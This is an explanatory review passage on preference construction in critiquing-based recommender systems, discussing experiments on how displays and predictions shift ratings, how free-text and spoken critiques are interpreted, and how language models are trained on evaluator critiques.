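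The classic evidence that people form their preferences when asked comes from gambling experiments that Lichtenstein and Slovic published in 1971. Many people choose a bet with a good chance of a small win over a bet with a small chance of a large win, yet put a higher price on the second bet. Someone reading off a stored ranking would not reverse it when the question changed. *Designing interfaces for explicit preference elicitation* (Pommeranz, Broekens and colleagues, 2012) describes a similar finding by Fischer and colleagues about attributes. In three studies, people gave the most important attribute more weight when choosing between options than when naming a value that would make the options equal.

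People can construct a preference from memories they already have. Pommeranz and colleagues describe a theory by Weber and Johnson in which people build each judgement from whatever relevant memories come to mind. The student already had the memory of a cold walk home in January, but whether she recalls it when she looks at option 5 may depend on whether the screen lists the distance in minutes.

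A formula by Tversky and Simonson makes the disagreement precise. Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift (2008) discuss it in *The Synthesis of Preference*. The value of an option *x* when a person sees it among a set of options *S* is:

*V*(*x*, *S*) = *v*(*x*) + *θ* × *g*(*x*, *S*)

Here *v* is the value the option has for the person in any setting, *g* is what the other options on the screen add to or subtract from that value, and *θ* is the weight of that influence. If *θ* is zero, the tool can only reveal preferences. The larger *θ* is, the more the display contributes to them.

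Suppose the student sees option 1, the furnished room for 400 francs, next to option 4, the studio for 600 francs, and values them at 6 and 5.5, so she prefers the room. The system then adds option 7, which costs 800 francs and is slightly further away than option 4. Option 4 beats it on both rent and distance, while option 1 beats it only on rent. People often find an option more attractive when they see it beside one that it clearly beats, so suppose *g* is 2 for option 4 and *θ* is 0.5. Option 4 now scores 6.5 and overtakes the room, although the student has learned nothing new about either. (The numbers are invented.) A researcher couldn't tell from a log of this one screen how much of the 6.5 came from the student's own valuation of the studio and how much from the presence of option 7. To find out, the researcher would have to vary the set of flats and see whether the order changed.

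Kivetz and colleagues point out that effects like this one depend on existing preferences. Option 7 makes option 4 look good only because the student already prefers lower rents and shorter walks. The display affected how much she was willing to pay for the shorter walk. This suggests a similar division within critiques. "Cheaper" states a direction of preference that the student probably had before she saw the display. The weights and penalty slopes that a recommender derives from "cheaper" are exchange rates between attributes, which she is more likely to have worked out on the spot.

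### Experience and dispositions

Hoeffler and Ariely take a middle position, in which people construct preferences when a kind of product is new to them and settle on more stable ones with experience. An expectant father buying his first pushchair doesn't know whether he wants a heavy, stable one or a light one. If he buys the heavy one and spends two years lifting it onto buses, he learns that he wants a light one.

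To watch this happen from the beginning, they needed something nobody had shopped for. They used unpleasant noises. Each noise had a loudness, a length and a number of points that counted towards the listener's pay, so a louder noise could be worth enduring. The 84 students began with 20 practice trials in one of four conditions:

- reading descriptions of noises
- reading the descriptions and hearing the noises
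- making easy choices, in which one noise was as loud and as long as the other but paid less
- making hard choices, in which every noise was better in some respect and worse in another

All the students then chose between two noises in each of 45 pairs and heard the one they picked each time. Finally, they divided 100 points among the ten noises according to how much they liked each one. Hoeffler and Ariely counted a violation whenever a student chose one noise over another but later gave the chosen noise fewer points.

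Students who had only heard the noises in practice contradicted their final scores in 35% of the early choices and 21% of the last ones. Students who had practised on hard choices showed no significant decline. Hoeffler and Ariely take this as a sign that the practice had already settled their preferences, but the evidence is weak, because the total number of contradictions didn't differ significantly between the conditions being compared. A clearer result was that students who had practised on easy choices expressed stronger preferences afterwards than those who had practised on hard ones, though they were no more consistent. They seem to have felt surer of their preferences only because the practice choices had been easy.

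In another of their studies, 39 students made 12 choices, each from three microwave ovens, and then rated all six ovens that had appeared. Their choices conflicted with their ratings 60% of the time in the first half and 49% in the second. Hoeffler and Ariely interpret this drop as preferences stabilizing. But random picks would conflict with the ratings about two thirds of the time, so the early choices were only slightly better than random, and about half of the later ones still conflicted with ratings the same person gave minutes afterwards.

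A fall in violations also doesn't show that the students were approaching a preference they had from the start. If their preferences had drifted in an arbitrary direction, their last choices would still agree best with the final ratings, because those choices were made closest in time to the ratings. Hoeffler and Ariely distinguish between settling on a trade-off and acquiring a new taste, as when people who start with sweet, light beers come to like bitter ones.

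Itamar Simonson, a marketing researcher, defended inherent preferences more directly in 2008, meaning stable dispositions that a person has before anyone tests them, even towards things that don't exist yet. His example was a pillow he liked as soon as he came across it in a shop. He argued that psychologists had overstated how much people construct their preferences by designing experiments to produce this effect, with carefully matched options and conspicuous reference points. Inherent preferences should have more influence when people experience a product.

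Kivetz and colleagues largely agree, but place the stable preferences at a more general level. A person may have a lasting preference for fast computing without any stored view on the number of processor cores. They would have to translate one into the other in the shop, and that step is open to influence. Similarly, the student might have a settled liking for quiet but no opinion about top-floor flats until she sees one. This would explain why people state means objectives so easily, since they would know what they want in general and improvise the attribute.

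Bettman, Luce and Payne were less sympathetic, replying in *Preference construction and preference stability* (2008) that theories of construction already allow for stable preferences and that it is unclear what "inherent" means. A person who builds an answer from the same memories in the same way each time will give a stable answer, so stable answers in an experiment are not evidence against construction. Kivetz and colleagues concede a related difficulty with Simonson's position. When a shopper falls for a pillow, a dormant preference may have become active, or something in the shop may have produced the attraction without the shopper noticing. It is hard to design a test that could rule out either explanation.

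By 2021, recommender researchers had mostly moved towards the view that people construct their preferences during the recommendation process. *Towards psychology-aware preference construction in recommender systems* (2021), a review that covers critiquing, starts from this view and treats personality, emotional state and cognitive biases as influences on the preferences people construct.

### Recommenders that moved people's answers

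In *Is seeing believing?* (2003), Cosley and colleagues tested whether a recommender's predictions affect the ratings it then collects. Users of the film site MovieLens re-rated films they had rated before. Some saw a "predicted" rating, which was really their own earlier rating or that rating moved one point up or down. Their new ratings shifted towards the number they saw, whether or not it was accurate.

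In the lecture *Explanations and Interface Variations*, Sami (2009) reports that users repeated their earlier rating about 60% of the time without a prompt, and more often when the site displayed that rating. A site can therefore make people look more consistent by reminding them what they said. But the users may have seen some of these films years earlier and sensibly treated the number as a clue to a half-forgotten opinion. The number would then have influenced their memory, which could happen whether people discover their preferences or form them during the interaction.

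Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues ruled out this explanation in *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013) by having people rate something they had just watched for the first time. In the first of three experiments, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom and rated it from 1 to 5. Most of them also saw a predicted rating, which the experimenters had made up and randomly set to either 4.5 or 1.5. Some saw it before the episode and some after it. For others, the screen described the recommender as an early test version.

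| When and how the prediction appeared | Average rating after "4.5" | Average rating after "1.5" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the episode | 3.48 | 2.78 | 0.70 |
| After the episode | 3.43 | 2.88 | 0.55 |
| Before the episode, from a "test version" | 3.08 | 2.83 | 0.25 |

People who saw no prediction gave an average of 3.22. The gap of 0.70 is 0.71 standard deviations, which researchers usually class as a medium to large effect. For the test version, the gap was 0.25, too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers conclude that the effect depends on how reliable the recommender seems. But with about 30 people in each group, the two gaps would differ by at least this much by chance about one time in five, so this experiment alone is weak support for that conclusion.

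The second row bears most directly on the dispute. A number that appears after the credits can't change how funny someone found the episode while watching it, so it must have affected how they turned that experience into a rating. On the discovery account, these people had an opinion and reported it inaccurately. On the construction account, they had an experience but no opinion on a five-point scale until they had to give one, and the number helped form it. It would help to measure whether people who saw "4.5" were more likely to watch another episode the following week. If they weren't, the prediction probably changed only what they wrote down.

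The second experiment had 197 participants and used a working recommender that predicted ratings from each person's own tastes. The experimenters raised some predictions by 1.5 points, lowered some by 1.5, left some unchanged and hid the rest. On average, people rated the show 0.40 points above the true prediction when they had seen a raised one, and 0.12 below it when they had seen a lowered one. Ratings were about the same whether people had seen an accurate prediction or none (0.13 and 0.14 points above the true prediction). A three-point difference in the prediction shown thus led to a difference of about half a point in the ratings.

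The system limited its selection to shows with predicted ratings between 2.5 and 3.5, which left room to shift the predictions. People are likely to feel lukewarm about these shows. In the kidney experiments, people were least consistent when their priorities nearly balanced, and a made-up prediction may also have the most influence then. Someone who loves or hates a show would probably be harder to influence.

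In a third experiment, with jokes, ratings shifted in proportion to how far the experimenters had moved the prediction. The group later compared seven ways of showing a prediction in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2019), and none removed the effect. The gap between ratings given after raised predictions and after lowered ones was smallest for a two-valued display (0.45 points) and largest for a precise number (0.80).

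Nobody in these experiments gave a critique. Star ratings are especially easy to influence this way because the prediction and the answer use the same scale, whereas a student who says "closer" isn't copying a number from the screen. For critiquing, the more relevant question is whether a tool that offers certain attributes makes people care more about them.

Häubl and Murray tested this in a controlled shopping experiment in 2003. They varied which product attributes they included in an electronic recommendation agent, a program that helps shoppers choose between products. All else being equal, shoppers gave an attribute more weight in their purchases when the agent included it. The effect could persist when shoppers later chose without an agent.

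A critiquing menu makes the same kind of selection. If its buttons say "cheaper" and "closer" but not "quieter", the student may come to judge flats by rent and distance, and continue to do so on a different site. A milder reading is that shoppers who know little about a product may reasonably assume that a designer included an attribute because it matters for that product. They would then have formed a new belief about which attributes serve what they already wanted. An experimenter could check this by telling shoppers that the attributes had been chosen at random. If shoppers then stopped giving those attributes extra weight, the mistaken belief would be the likely cause. If they continued, the tool would have changed something that correcting the belief didn't undo.

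### How long the effect lasts

Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008), in *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, found that preferences constructed while making a choice did not last. They asked 28 students to imagine looking for a first job and to rate features such as a long commute or a private office from −5 to 5. The students then chose between two offers, one with better pay and more holiday, the other with a private office and a shorter commute. The students rated the same features again right after choosing and a third time a week later, when they learned that both employers had moved away.

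Simon and colleagues combined the ratings into a score for how far each student's tastes favoured the job they chose. The score was 0.41 before the students saw the offers, 0.95 just after they decided and 0.10 a week later. So the students had leaned slightly towards their eventual choice from the start, and deciding temporarily more than doubled that lean. Simon and colleagues think this exaggeration helps people decide, because it is hard to choose between two nearly equal offers until one looks clearly better.

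A second experiment with 82 students shortened the wait to about 15 minutes and added another pair of jobs. In three of the four groups of choosers, the ratings had already returned to about where they began. In the fourth group, which chose the better-paid job, the lean towards that job was 0.31 at the start and still 1.19 at the last measurement.

One problem is that the questions asked right after the decision named the employer ("At Bonnie's Best, you will be given a medium sized cubicle"), while those asked before and later did not. A student who had just chosen Bonnie's Best might rate its cubicle more highly out of goodwill towards the job, without any change in what they thought of cubicles. That effect would disappear once the questions stopped naming the employer. Simon and colleagues reply that this is unlikely to have moved the ratings of every feature in the predicted direction,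 but liking one employer as a whole could do that. The exceptional group is better evidence of a real shift, since its ratings stayed high after the original wording returned.

The importance ratings also took longer to recover. Before the offers, students gave equal weight (5.7 out of 8) to the features that favored their eventual choice and those that counted against it. Just after choosing, the weights were 5.9 and 4.57, and a week later they were 5.16 and 4.75. The difference had shrunk from 1.33 to 0.41, so about 30% of it remained. With 28 people, the remaining difference may be noise, but Häubl and Murray found that a recommender could change weights for longer.

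The two results are compatible if the effect depends on how well people know the attributes. Simon and colleagues expect lasting effects mainly when someone meets unfamiliar features, such as a first-time parent looking at pushchairs. Students already have views on money and commuting, so the decision may only have exaggerated these views temporarily. This explanation also fits Hoeffler and Ariely's middle position. It implies that recommenders are most likely to change people's preferences permanently for unfamiliar products, which are also the products people most need help with.

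Temporary effects cause a different problem if a system stores them. Suppose the student spends an evening on the site and, just before choosing option 4, says she doesn't mind the rent at all. By the next morning she may mind it as much as before. A preference model that keeps everything she said would keep that exaggeration and apply it the next time she looks for a flat.

### Observations that could separate the accounts

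No single observation settles the question, but some patterns fit one account much better than the other.

A preference that appears during a session and fades within the hour was probably created by the session. But one that lasts may have existed before, or the tool may have created it, as in Häubl and Murray's experiment. To use persistence as a test, a researcher needs to measure preferences before the person first uses the tool. The measurement also influences people, because a questionnaire that asks about distance makes them think about distance. One solution is to give the questionnaire to only half of the participants and check whether it changes how they behave later.

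A more informative test is whether people who used different tools make similar choices. One randomly chosen group would use a tool whose menus emphasize rent, and another would use a tool that emphasizes distance. Everyone would then study the whole catalogue, with the same facts in the same format, and choose a flat. If people are discovering preferences they already had, the two groups should choose similar flats, since random assignment makes the groups alike and both now have the same information. If the tools formed their preferences, the first group should still choose cheaper flats. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 40% choosing a cheap flat, the experiment would need nearly 100 people per group, while many critiquing trials had about 20.

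Even then, agreement would be limited evidence. All critiquing tools describe a flat as a list of attributes, which may lead people to neglect things that don't fit in a list, such as whether it feels gloomy. Two tools could produce matching results because they share this bias. And if a tool made some people care more about rent and others less, the averages would hide both effects.

The third test is whether the person stands by the preference after learning everything relevant, including what the tool did. Suppose the student learns that the system added option 7 to the screen, and that people tend to like option 4 more when they see the two together. If she then goes back to the room for 400 francs, she rejects that influence. MovieLens users seem to have had some sense of being influenced. Cosley and colleagues found that users could detect a system that manipulated its predictions,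 even though the predictions affected their ratings.

If she keeps option 4, that doesn't prove she preferred it all along, because the tool may have given her reasons to like it. Her later satisfaction isn't a better test. Bettman, Luce and Payne note that the way people construct a preference can affect how much they enjoy the thing itself, so a student whom the tool taught to value a short walk may really enjoy her five-minute walk more. Whether she endorses the preference is relevant to a different question, whether a system should act on it. People can form a taste late, with help, and still have good reason to want others to respect it. Someone who aims to serve the student may care more about whether she endorses her preference than about when she formed it.

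### What decision accuracy and simulated users assume

Decision accuracy, the main measure of success in critiquing research, rests on the implicit assumption that people discover their preferences rather than form them during the interaction. The option a person prefers after reviewing the catalogue counts as the one they wanted all along. But by then the person has already seen the tool's selection, used the attributes it offers and made a choice with it, all of which may have influenced what they prefer.

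If the results of Simon and colleagues carry over to flats, people usually review the catalogue at a bad time, within minutes of choosing, when the chosen option looks better to them than it did before or will later. Suppose one tool leads 40% of people to the flat they would have liked best and another leads 60% there, and that with each tool three in ten of the others keep their choice at the review merely because it is theirs. Measured accuracy is then 58% for the first tool and 72% for the second. Both figures are too high, and the gap between the tools has shrunk from 20 points to 14. As long as this tendency is equally common with both tools, comparisons understate the difference between them, and the ranking is more trustworthy than the percentages.

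The ranking fails if one tool is more persuasive. A third tool might also lead only 40% of people to the right flat, but convince half of the others that they had picked the one they wanted. It would score 70%, about the same as the tool that really worked better. A designer could therefore raise a recommender's score either by helping people find what they like or by getting them to like what they found, and the score wouldn't show which had happened. A recommender that displays its prediction before checking it against the person's rating has a similar advantage. If ratings move a sixth of the way towards the displayed prediction, a prediction that is one point too high will look only about 0.83 points too high.

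Waiting a week before the review would remove the short-lived part of the problem. To detect the lasting part, the experiment needs a comparison group that the FlatFinder studies lacked: people who study the whole catalogue without using the tool first. If their final choices were different kinds of flats from those chosen by people who had used the tool, the tool would have affected the standard used to judge it.

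Still, there is some evidence that tools do not simply make people's preferences for them. If they did, most people would keep what they had chosen, but most participants in the trade-off study gave up their first choice, as did more than half of those who began with the plain version of FlatFinder. These people evidently judged the tool's result by something the tool had not supplied, perhaps a preference they already had or one they formed while reading through the catalogue. The low scores are more informative here than the high ones, since a high score could come from either good search or the tool's influence.

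Simulations assume that users only discover their preferences, because programmers fix the simulated users' preferences before the first cycle. In Tversky and Simonson's formula, this means setting *θ* to zero. Such simulations can validly compare how fast algorithms search, but they cannot show that people have stable preferences or that a tool leaves those preferences unchanged.

A programmer could build a simulated user whose preferences change. The user might start with equal weights for all attributes and, in each cycle, shift a little weight towards those the menu mentioned. Two algorithms that reach the same target in the same number of cycles might then leave their users wanting quite different things. The programmer would also have to decide whether success means finding the flat that suits the user's initial weights or the one that suits their final weights. With a fixed target,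 these are always the same flat, so the simulations have never required this choice.

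## How free-text critiques are interpreted

Unlike a "cheaper" button, which has a fixed meaning, a typed comment has to be interpreted. Suppose the student looks at a flat and types "a bit gloomy for that price", which no button on the site could express. Before the system can use the comment, it has to work out which attribute she means, whether she wants more or less of it, by how much, and why. The attribute is daylight, which the catalogue doesn't list, and she wants more of it. How much more is unclear, since "a bit" may mean the flat is only slightly gloomy or may just be polite. "For that price" suggests she would put up with the gloom if the flat cost less, so the system could sensibly recommend either a brighter flat or a cheaper one.

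### From "not good for a date" to a romantic restaurant

Latent critiquing systems accept complaints only about phrases that already occur in reviews. Bursztyn, Healey and colleagues (2021), in *It doesn't look good for a date*, removed that restriction for a restaurant recommender. Their program works like this:

1. A diner looks at a restaurant and says "It doesn't look good for a date".
2. The program adds this to a prompt for GPT-3, a language model from 2020, after ten worked examples. One of them pairs "It looks cheap" with "I prefer a fancier place". The prompt ends with "I prefer", and GPT-3 completes the sentence with something like "a more romantic place".
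3. A second model converts this preference into a vector. It does the same for 2,865 positive sentences from customer reviews of 15 restaurants.
4. The program finds the review sentence with the most similar vector, such as "Perfect for a romantic dinner", and recommends the restaurant it describes.

The second step is needed because similar vectors often show only that two sentences share a topic. When Bursztyn and colleagues skipped it and searched with "I don't really like seafood", the top three results included a customer's praise for the scallops and the sea bass. When they used the step, it changed the critique to "I prefer beef or chicken", and the first result praised a beef brisket.

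The method was tested on 340 critiques. Of these, 46 came from people trying an earlier prototype, and the researchers adapted the other 294 from a collection of indirect answers to yes-or-no questions. GPT-3 produced an accurate preference for 298 of them (87.6%). Most of the inaccurate preferences were vague. For example, GPT-3 turned "Jalapeños are my limit" into "I prefer food without jalapeños", though the speaker presumably eats jalapeños but nothing hotter.

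The researchers also joined critiques into pairs and triples, which made 1,020 test cases, and had a judge mark whether the retrieved sentences suited each case. The top sentence was suitable 25.6% of the time when the program searched with the raw critique and 57.4% with the inferred preference. Among the 170 single critiques for which inferring the preference helped, 78 required common sense ("It has a freaking band!" means the diner wants somewhere quieter). In another 40, the diner named the opposite of what they wanted, and in 38 they ruled out one kind of food or feature without saying what they wanted instead.

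Bursztyn and colleagues trained a stronger search model to rank review sentences, to test whether it could learn to do this interpretation by itself. On the hardest of three tasks, its top result scored 0.50 out of 1 with raw critiques and 0.79 with inferred preferences. On another task, it did best with both (0.81, against 0.73 with preferences alone), which suggests that rewriting critiques as preferences sometimes loses information.

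More than 40% of the top results were still unsuitable after the rewriting. Misreadings can explain only about half of these, even if every misreading ruined the result and a pair or triple failed whenever GPT-3 misread any part of it. The rest must be due to the search or to the catalogue, whose 15 restaurants can't suit everyone.

The judges were also not the people who had made the critiques. Someone who dislikes seafood may be a vegetarian, in which case GPT-3 invented the preference "I prefer beef or chicken". The program also doesn't take into account the restaurant on the screen, although "too expensive" means something different after a $20 meal than after a $200 one. Language models have improved so much since GPT-3 that the 87.6% figure is a poor guide to current error rates. But even a perfect model couldn't infer from the sentence about seafood whether the speaker eats meat.

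### Words that mean different things to different people

If the student asks for somewhere "cosier", the system may identify the attribute and direction correctly and still show her the wrong flat, because people disagree about which flats are cosy. *On Interpretation and Measurement of Soft Attributes for Recommendation* (Balog, Radlinski and Karatzoglou, 2021) calls such properties soft attributes. It makes sense to say that one item has more of a soft attribute than another, but the attribute is not a fact that everyone could verify and agree on.

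The researchers took 60 soft attributes from recorded conversations about films, including "violent", "predictable" and "artsy". Fewer than half of these appeared in a standard set of film tags. Paid workers first marked which of 300 popular films they had seen. For each attribute, a worker then got one of those films as a reference and sorted about ten others into three piles. For "violent", the piles were less violent than the reference, about as violent, and more violent. Workers therefore had to consider the attribute even for films they might never have described that way, but didn't have to rate it numerically. The sorting produced about 250,000 comparisons between pairs of films.

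Balog and colleagues then scored how far different people agreed on the order of the same two films. "Scary" had the highest score and "overrated" the lowest. The scores look reassuring, but the formula they print is generous. It counts a tie as agreement with either order, and it compares each judgement with itself as well as with other people's. If two people put a pair of films in opposite orders, the score is 0.5 instead of 0. Most pairs had only two judges, and in that case doubling the score and subtracting 1 gives the share of pairs on which the two did not contradict each other:

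| Attribute | Published score | Pairs without a contradiction, if two people judged each |
|---|---|---|
| Scary | 0.962 | 92% |
| Violent | 0.946 | 89% |
| Romantic | 0.885 | 77% |
| Original | 0.808 | 62% |
| Boring | 0.791 | 58% |
| Overrated | 0.766 | 53% |

Two people tossing coins would avoid contradicting each other half the time. A recommender can therefore learn from the public what "less scary" means, but other people's opinions of what is boring are a poor guide to what a particular viewer will find boring. The figures compare different people, so they don't show how often one person would sort the same films differently a second time.

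To act on a critique such as "less violent", a system needs to rank films by violence. Balog and colleagues represented each film as a vector learned from ratings and looked for the direction in which violence increases. When they learned the direction from how workers had sorted films, the ranking scored 0.485 on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect, so it put roughly three quarters of the pairs in the right order. When they inferred it from reviews, the best score was 0.200. Judgements from about 20 people per attribute were enough to get close to the best result.

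An older kind of test would not have revealed the difficulty, because it checks only whether a ranking separates films that many people tagged "violent" from films that nobody did. Searching the reviews for that word scored 0.800 on this test. But someone who asks for a less violent film than the one they just saw is often choosing among films that all contain some violence.

The sorting also roughly indicates how much change people expect. Workers put about a third of the films in the "about the same" pile, so a film that is only slightly less violent probably won't satisfy the critique. A film with no violence may be a bigger change than the person wanted. Balog and colleagues suggest using the middle pile to set the smallest difference that counts.

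Their rankings were the same for everyone and did worst on the attributes that people disagreed about. In *Discovering Personalized Semantics for Soft Attributes in Recommender Systems*, Göpfert, Haig and colleagues (2022) tried to learn what a word means to each person, and distinguished two ways in which a word can be subjective. With subjectivity of degree, two students may rank flats identically from least to most cosy but disagree about where "cosy" begins, so the system needs a different threshold for each student. With subjectivity of sense, one student may use "cosy" to mean small and warm while the other means quiet and softly lit, so the system needs a different ranking for each.

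Göpfert and colleagues start with a recommender trained only on ratings. They use the tags some users have given some films to find a direction in the model for each word. They then check whether users mean different things by the same word and link each user to a sense. They report that this captured users' meanings in artificial and real data, and that it improved recommendations when people critiqued them. They also argue that an attribute that leaves no trace in the ratings model is of limited use for expressing preferences. That may hold for most viewers, but not for someone with photosensitive epilepsy who asks for a film without flashing lights. The attribute matters a great deal to such viewers, who are probably too few to leave a trace in the ratings.

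### Critiquing by voice and in chat

Participants in these experiments weren't shopping for products they wanted. In *Recomment* (2013), Grasch, Felfernig and Florian Reinfrank let people critique compact cameras aloud. Their system shortened sessions and improved recommendations compared with an ordinary interface, but what people say about cameras is fairly predictable. In *On the Importance of Subtext in Recommender Systems* (2015), Grasch and Felfernig had people shop for a laptop by talking to SpeechRec, an animated assistant that covered 632 laptops with 40 attributes each.

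SpeechRec gives every statement a weight, which is the product of three numbers:

- **Certainty**, from 0 to 1, is how sure the program is of its reading. If someone just says "main memory", it assumes they want good main memory, with a certainty of 0.5.
- **Arousal**, from 0 to 2, is how forcefully the person spoke.
- **Polarity**, from −1 to 2, comes from words such as "not", "a little" and "very".

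If "main memory" has an arousal and a polarity of 1, its weight is 0.5. A clear and emphatic "very light" might get 1 × 1.5 × 2 = 3, six times as much. The method handles negation by reversing the sign. It is less convincing for amounts, because it treats "slightly cheaper" as a weak wish for a lower price, when the speaker may strongly want a slightly lower price.

Each critique loses weight as it ages, and halfway through its lifetime it has a quarter of its original weight. The program also considers only laptops that satisfy at least one of the person's latest requests, so that older requests can't override all of the latest ones.

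Grasch and Felfernig divided 66 people, mostly students and researchers, among SpeechRec, a version without these weights, and a conventional mouse-operated interface. They then compared the program's interpretation of all 579 spoken turns with a human reviewer's. The program could not interpret 230 turns (40%), misinterpreted part of another 55 (9.5%), and got 294 (51%) entirely right. When they replaced the speech recogniser's output with hand-typed transcripts, the program interpreted 442 turns (76%) correctly. About half of the errors therefore came from speech recognition, and the rest came from misinterpreting correctly recognised words.

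Users hardly noticed when the speech input failed, because the assistant usually covered the failure by asking a question of its own. They gave the speech input a median reliability rating of 2 on a scale from −3 to 3. Median sessions were 46% shorter than with the mouse, and people liked the final laptop somewhat better (p ≈ 0.07). Some of these differences may be due to the conventional interface, which offered only 100 laptops and 14 questions. The version of SpeechRec without weights brought much less improvement, so the qualifiers and tone of voice probably helped, but that version removed all the refinements together, so the comparison doesn't show which one mattered. People also talked freely about attributes that weren't on the screen, which a menu would have discouraged.

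People may still write as if they were pressing buttons when they are given a text box. In *MusicBot* (Jin, Cai and colleagues, 2019), 45 people used a chatbot to find five songs for a subway ride and five for a birthday party. One version accepted only critiques that people typed or spoke themselves, while the other could also suggest critiques. With the first version, people pressed buttons nine times per task on average, typed three messages and spoke one. Their messages averaged about two words. The bot failed to understand an average of 1.8 of these roughly four messages, but the spread is so large that a few people probably account for most of the failures. An instruction panel showed examples of critiques the bot supported, so people may have kept to what they expected it to understand.

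People accepted a song after 28% of the critiques they composed and 45% of those the bot suggested. Part of the gap may be due to the bot misreading people's own critiques, since it can't misread a suggestion it generated. But the gap may also be due to the bot tailoring its suggestions to the person's record and the songs in the playlist, and to people choosing when to ask for one.

In *Critiquing for Music Exploration in Conversational Recommender Systems*, Cai, Jin and Chen (2021) gave 107 people one of three versions of a similar bot. Users tended to write their own critiques after they had gradually formed new preferences during the conversation. Free-text critiques may therefore come mostly from later in a session, after the songs already played have had time to influence what people want.

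### Recommenders built on language models

A language model can interpret critiques without a list of word meanings like the ones the designers of SpeechRec and MusicBot wrote. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) describes systems that add the user's feedback to the prompt after each turn, so the model processes each new critique together with the earlier ones. This helps with remarks such as "actually, forget what I said about the price", which most of the older update rules could not handle. But these systems keep no explicit record of weights or penalties that the student could inspect and correct. The survey also warns that a model working only from prompts is not reliably tied to the catalogue and may recommend things that don't exist.

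Training a model on real critiques would require many people to use a conversational recommender first. Su, Pine and colleagues (2025), in *REGEN*, generated the critiques instead. They searched Amazon reviewers' purchase histories for consecutive purchases in the same narrow category, such as a red ballpoint pen followed by a black one. They told a language model to treat the first as the recommendation and the second as what the customer wanted, and to write a critique leading from one to the other. About 18% of consecutive purchases were similar enough to use. Another language model gave the critiques mostly favourable ratings for quality, specificity and relevance.

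Recommenders trained on this data made better recommendations when they received the critiques. That shows they can use a sentence that points to the next purchase, which is a useful ability. It doesn't show that they understand shoppers, because no shopper wrote the sentences. A customer who buys a red pen and then a black one may have been perfectly happy with the red one and wanted both. The model that wrote the critiques also knew the answer, so it could always say where to go next, while real people often know only what is wrong. (In *Enhance Large Language Models as Recommendation Systems with Collaborative Filtering* (2025), "critiques" are even further from the user: a separate model produces them from the tastes of similar people.)

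Rejections that don't name an alternative are hard to interpret and simulate. *Prompt Optimization for User Simulation in Conversational Recommender Systems* (2026) proposes scoring simulated users on how clearly they reject a film, how specific their reasons are, and how well they indicate what they would like instead. In a pilot, three graduate students scored ten such rejections, and their scores had an average correlation of 0.52. Ten rejections are too few to conclude much, but even human readers seem to differ over how clear and helpful a rejection is. A rejection can also combine several claims. *EnGRICH* (2026) prompts a model to separate the claims in a critique while keeping each one's polarity and qualifications.

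Some critiques rest on a false premise. Suppose the student looks at option 6, two minutes from the university, and asks for something closer, but the catalogue has nothing closer. A system that shows her another flat anyway misleads her. *RPCBench* (2026) tests general-purpose language models for this kind of failure, using 4,623 deliberately corrupted recommendation requests to see whether the models question the premise.

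### Misreading or a change of mind?

Suppose the student asks for somewhere cosier, the system shows her a small studio, and she replies "no, more space". The system may have made an interpretation error, taking "cosier" to mean smaller when she meant warmer. Or she may have wanted a small flat until she saw one, or she may have no settled view about size. The log would contain the same two messages from her in all three cases.

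Collecting more sentences doesn't necessarily help. To see why, take an attribute with two directions, such as more space or less. Let *c* be the probability that a critique expresses the direction the person usually prefers, and *q* the probability that the system reads the critique correctly. If the two errors are independent, the system records the person's usual preference with probability *cq* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *q*). The second term covers cases where the errors cancel out.

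| Critique expresses the usual preference (*c*) | System reads it correctly (*q*) | Record matches the usual preference |
|---|---|---|
| 86% | 100% | 86% |
| 100% | 86% | 86% |
| 95% | 90% | 86% |

The first row describes a hesitant person and a perfect reader, and the second a decided person and a poor reader. Swapping *c* and *q* leaves the formula unchanged, so the two cases are indistinguishable however many directions are recorded. This problem didn't arise in the kidney experiments because participants picked a patient, so nobody had to interpret their answers.

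Averaging several critiques helps only if the student wavers at random. If the system always reads "cosy" as "small", averaging won't correct the mistake and will only make the system look more certain. If users reject the next flat unusually often after saying "cosier", the system is probably misreading the word, though it could also be a word that undecided people tend to use.

Critique logs also depend on what the system shows. In *User Experience and The Role of Personalization in Critiquing-Based Conversational Recommendation*, Rana, Sanner and colleagues (2023) assigned 228 people to one of two restaurant recommenders. One used only their critiques, and the other also used a profile of restaurants they liked. People with the second recommender critiqued less and ran into fewer severe dead ends, in which no restaurant satisfied their critiques. So a short log can come from a person with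 few preferences or from a system whose recommendations already matched the person's preferences.

Separating the two kinds of error requires information from outside the log. Grasch and Felfernig's reviewer and transcripts supplied some, but a reviewer can only judge what a sentence would normally mean, and the speaker may have meant something else. Medlar and colleagues avoid much of the problem by fixing the wording in advance. For example, they would let people setting the volume of an office ringtone answer only "too quiet" or "too loud". This leaves little to misread but gives up most of what free text offers. A system could instead check its interpretation with the student ("smaller, or warmer?") before acting on it, though the question might suggest an answer.

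Balog and colleagues' sorting task could provide a cleaner test, although they didn't use it for this. The student would sort ten flats by how cosy they are, without saying which she would like to live in. If she later asked for a cosier flat than the one she was shown and rejected the next suggestion, the experimenter could check how she had ranked the two. Ranking the suggestion as less cosy would point to a misreading, but if she had ranked it as cosier, the system had interpreted the word correctly and something else about the flat, or a change in what she wanted, had put her off. She would have to sort flats for every soft attribute she mentioned, though, which could easily take longer than finding a flat.

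## Training language models on critiques requested from evaluators

Developers of language models also ask for critiques, but from evaluators paid to comment on a model's answers. Suppose someone wants a message to a landlord about a room, and an evaluator comments on the model's draft: "Too stiff, and it doesn't ask about the deposit." This draft is easy to fix, but the developer also wants the model to write better messages later, so they have to turn the comment into something a training algorithm can use.

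### Three ways to train on a critique

One way is to revise the answer and train on the revision. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) mentions an early example by Scheurer and colleagues from 2022, in which a language model used written feedback to improve its outputs and then learned to produce the improved versions directly. In the landlord example, the model would write a warmer message that asks about the deposit, and the developer would train it to give that message in reply to the original request. The developer can also pair the revision with the first draft and record the revision as the better one, which provides the kind of comparison used to train an ordinary reward model. Either way, the training data leaves out the evaluator's reasons, so if the model also made the message longer while revising it, training may reward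 length as well as warmth.

People don't always follow a critique when they revise, either. For *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recruited more than 7,000 people to critique answers and sent the critiques to separate groups of annotators, who edited the answers. In the early rounds, editors often ignored the critique and changed what they thought was wrong. The researchers kept some of these edits as bad examples for training an editing model.

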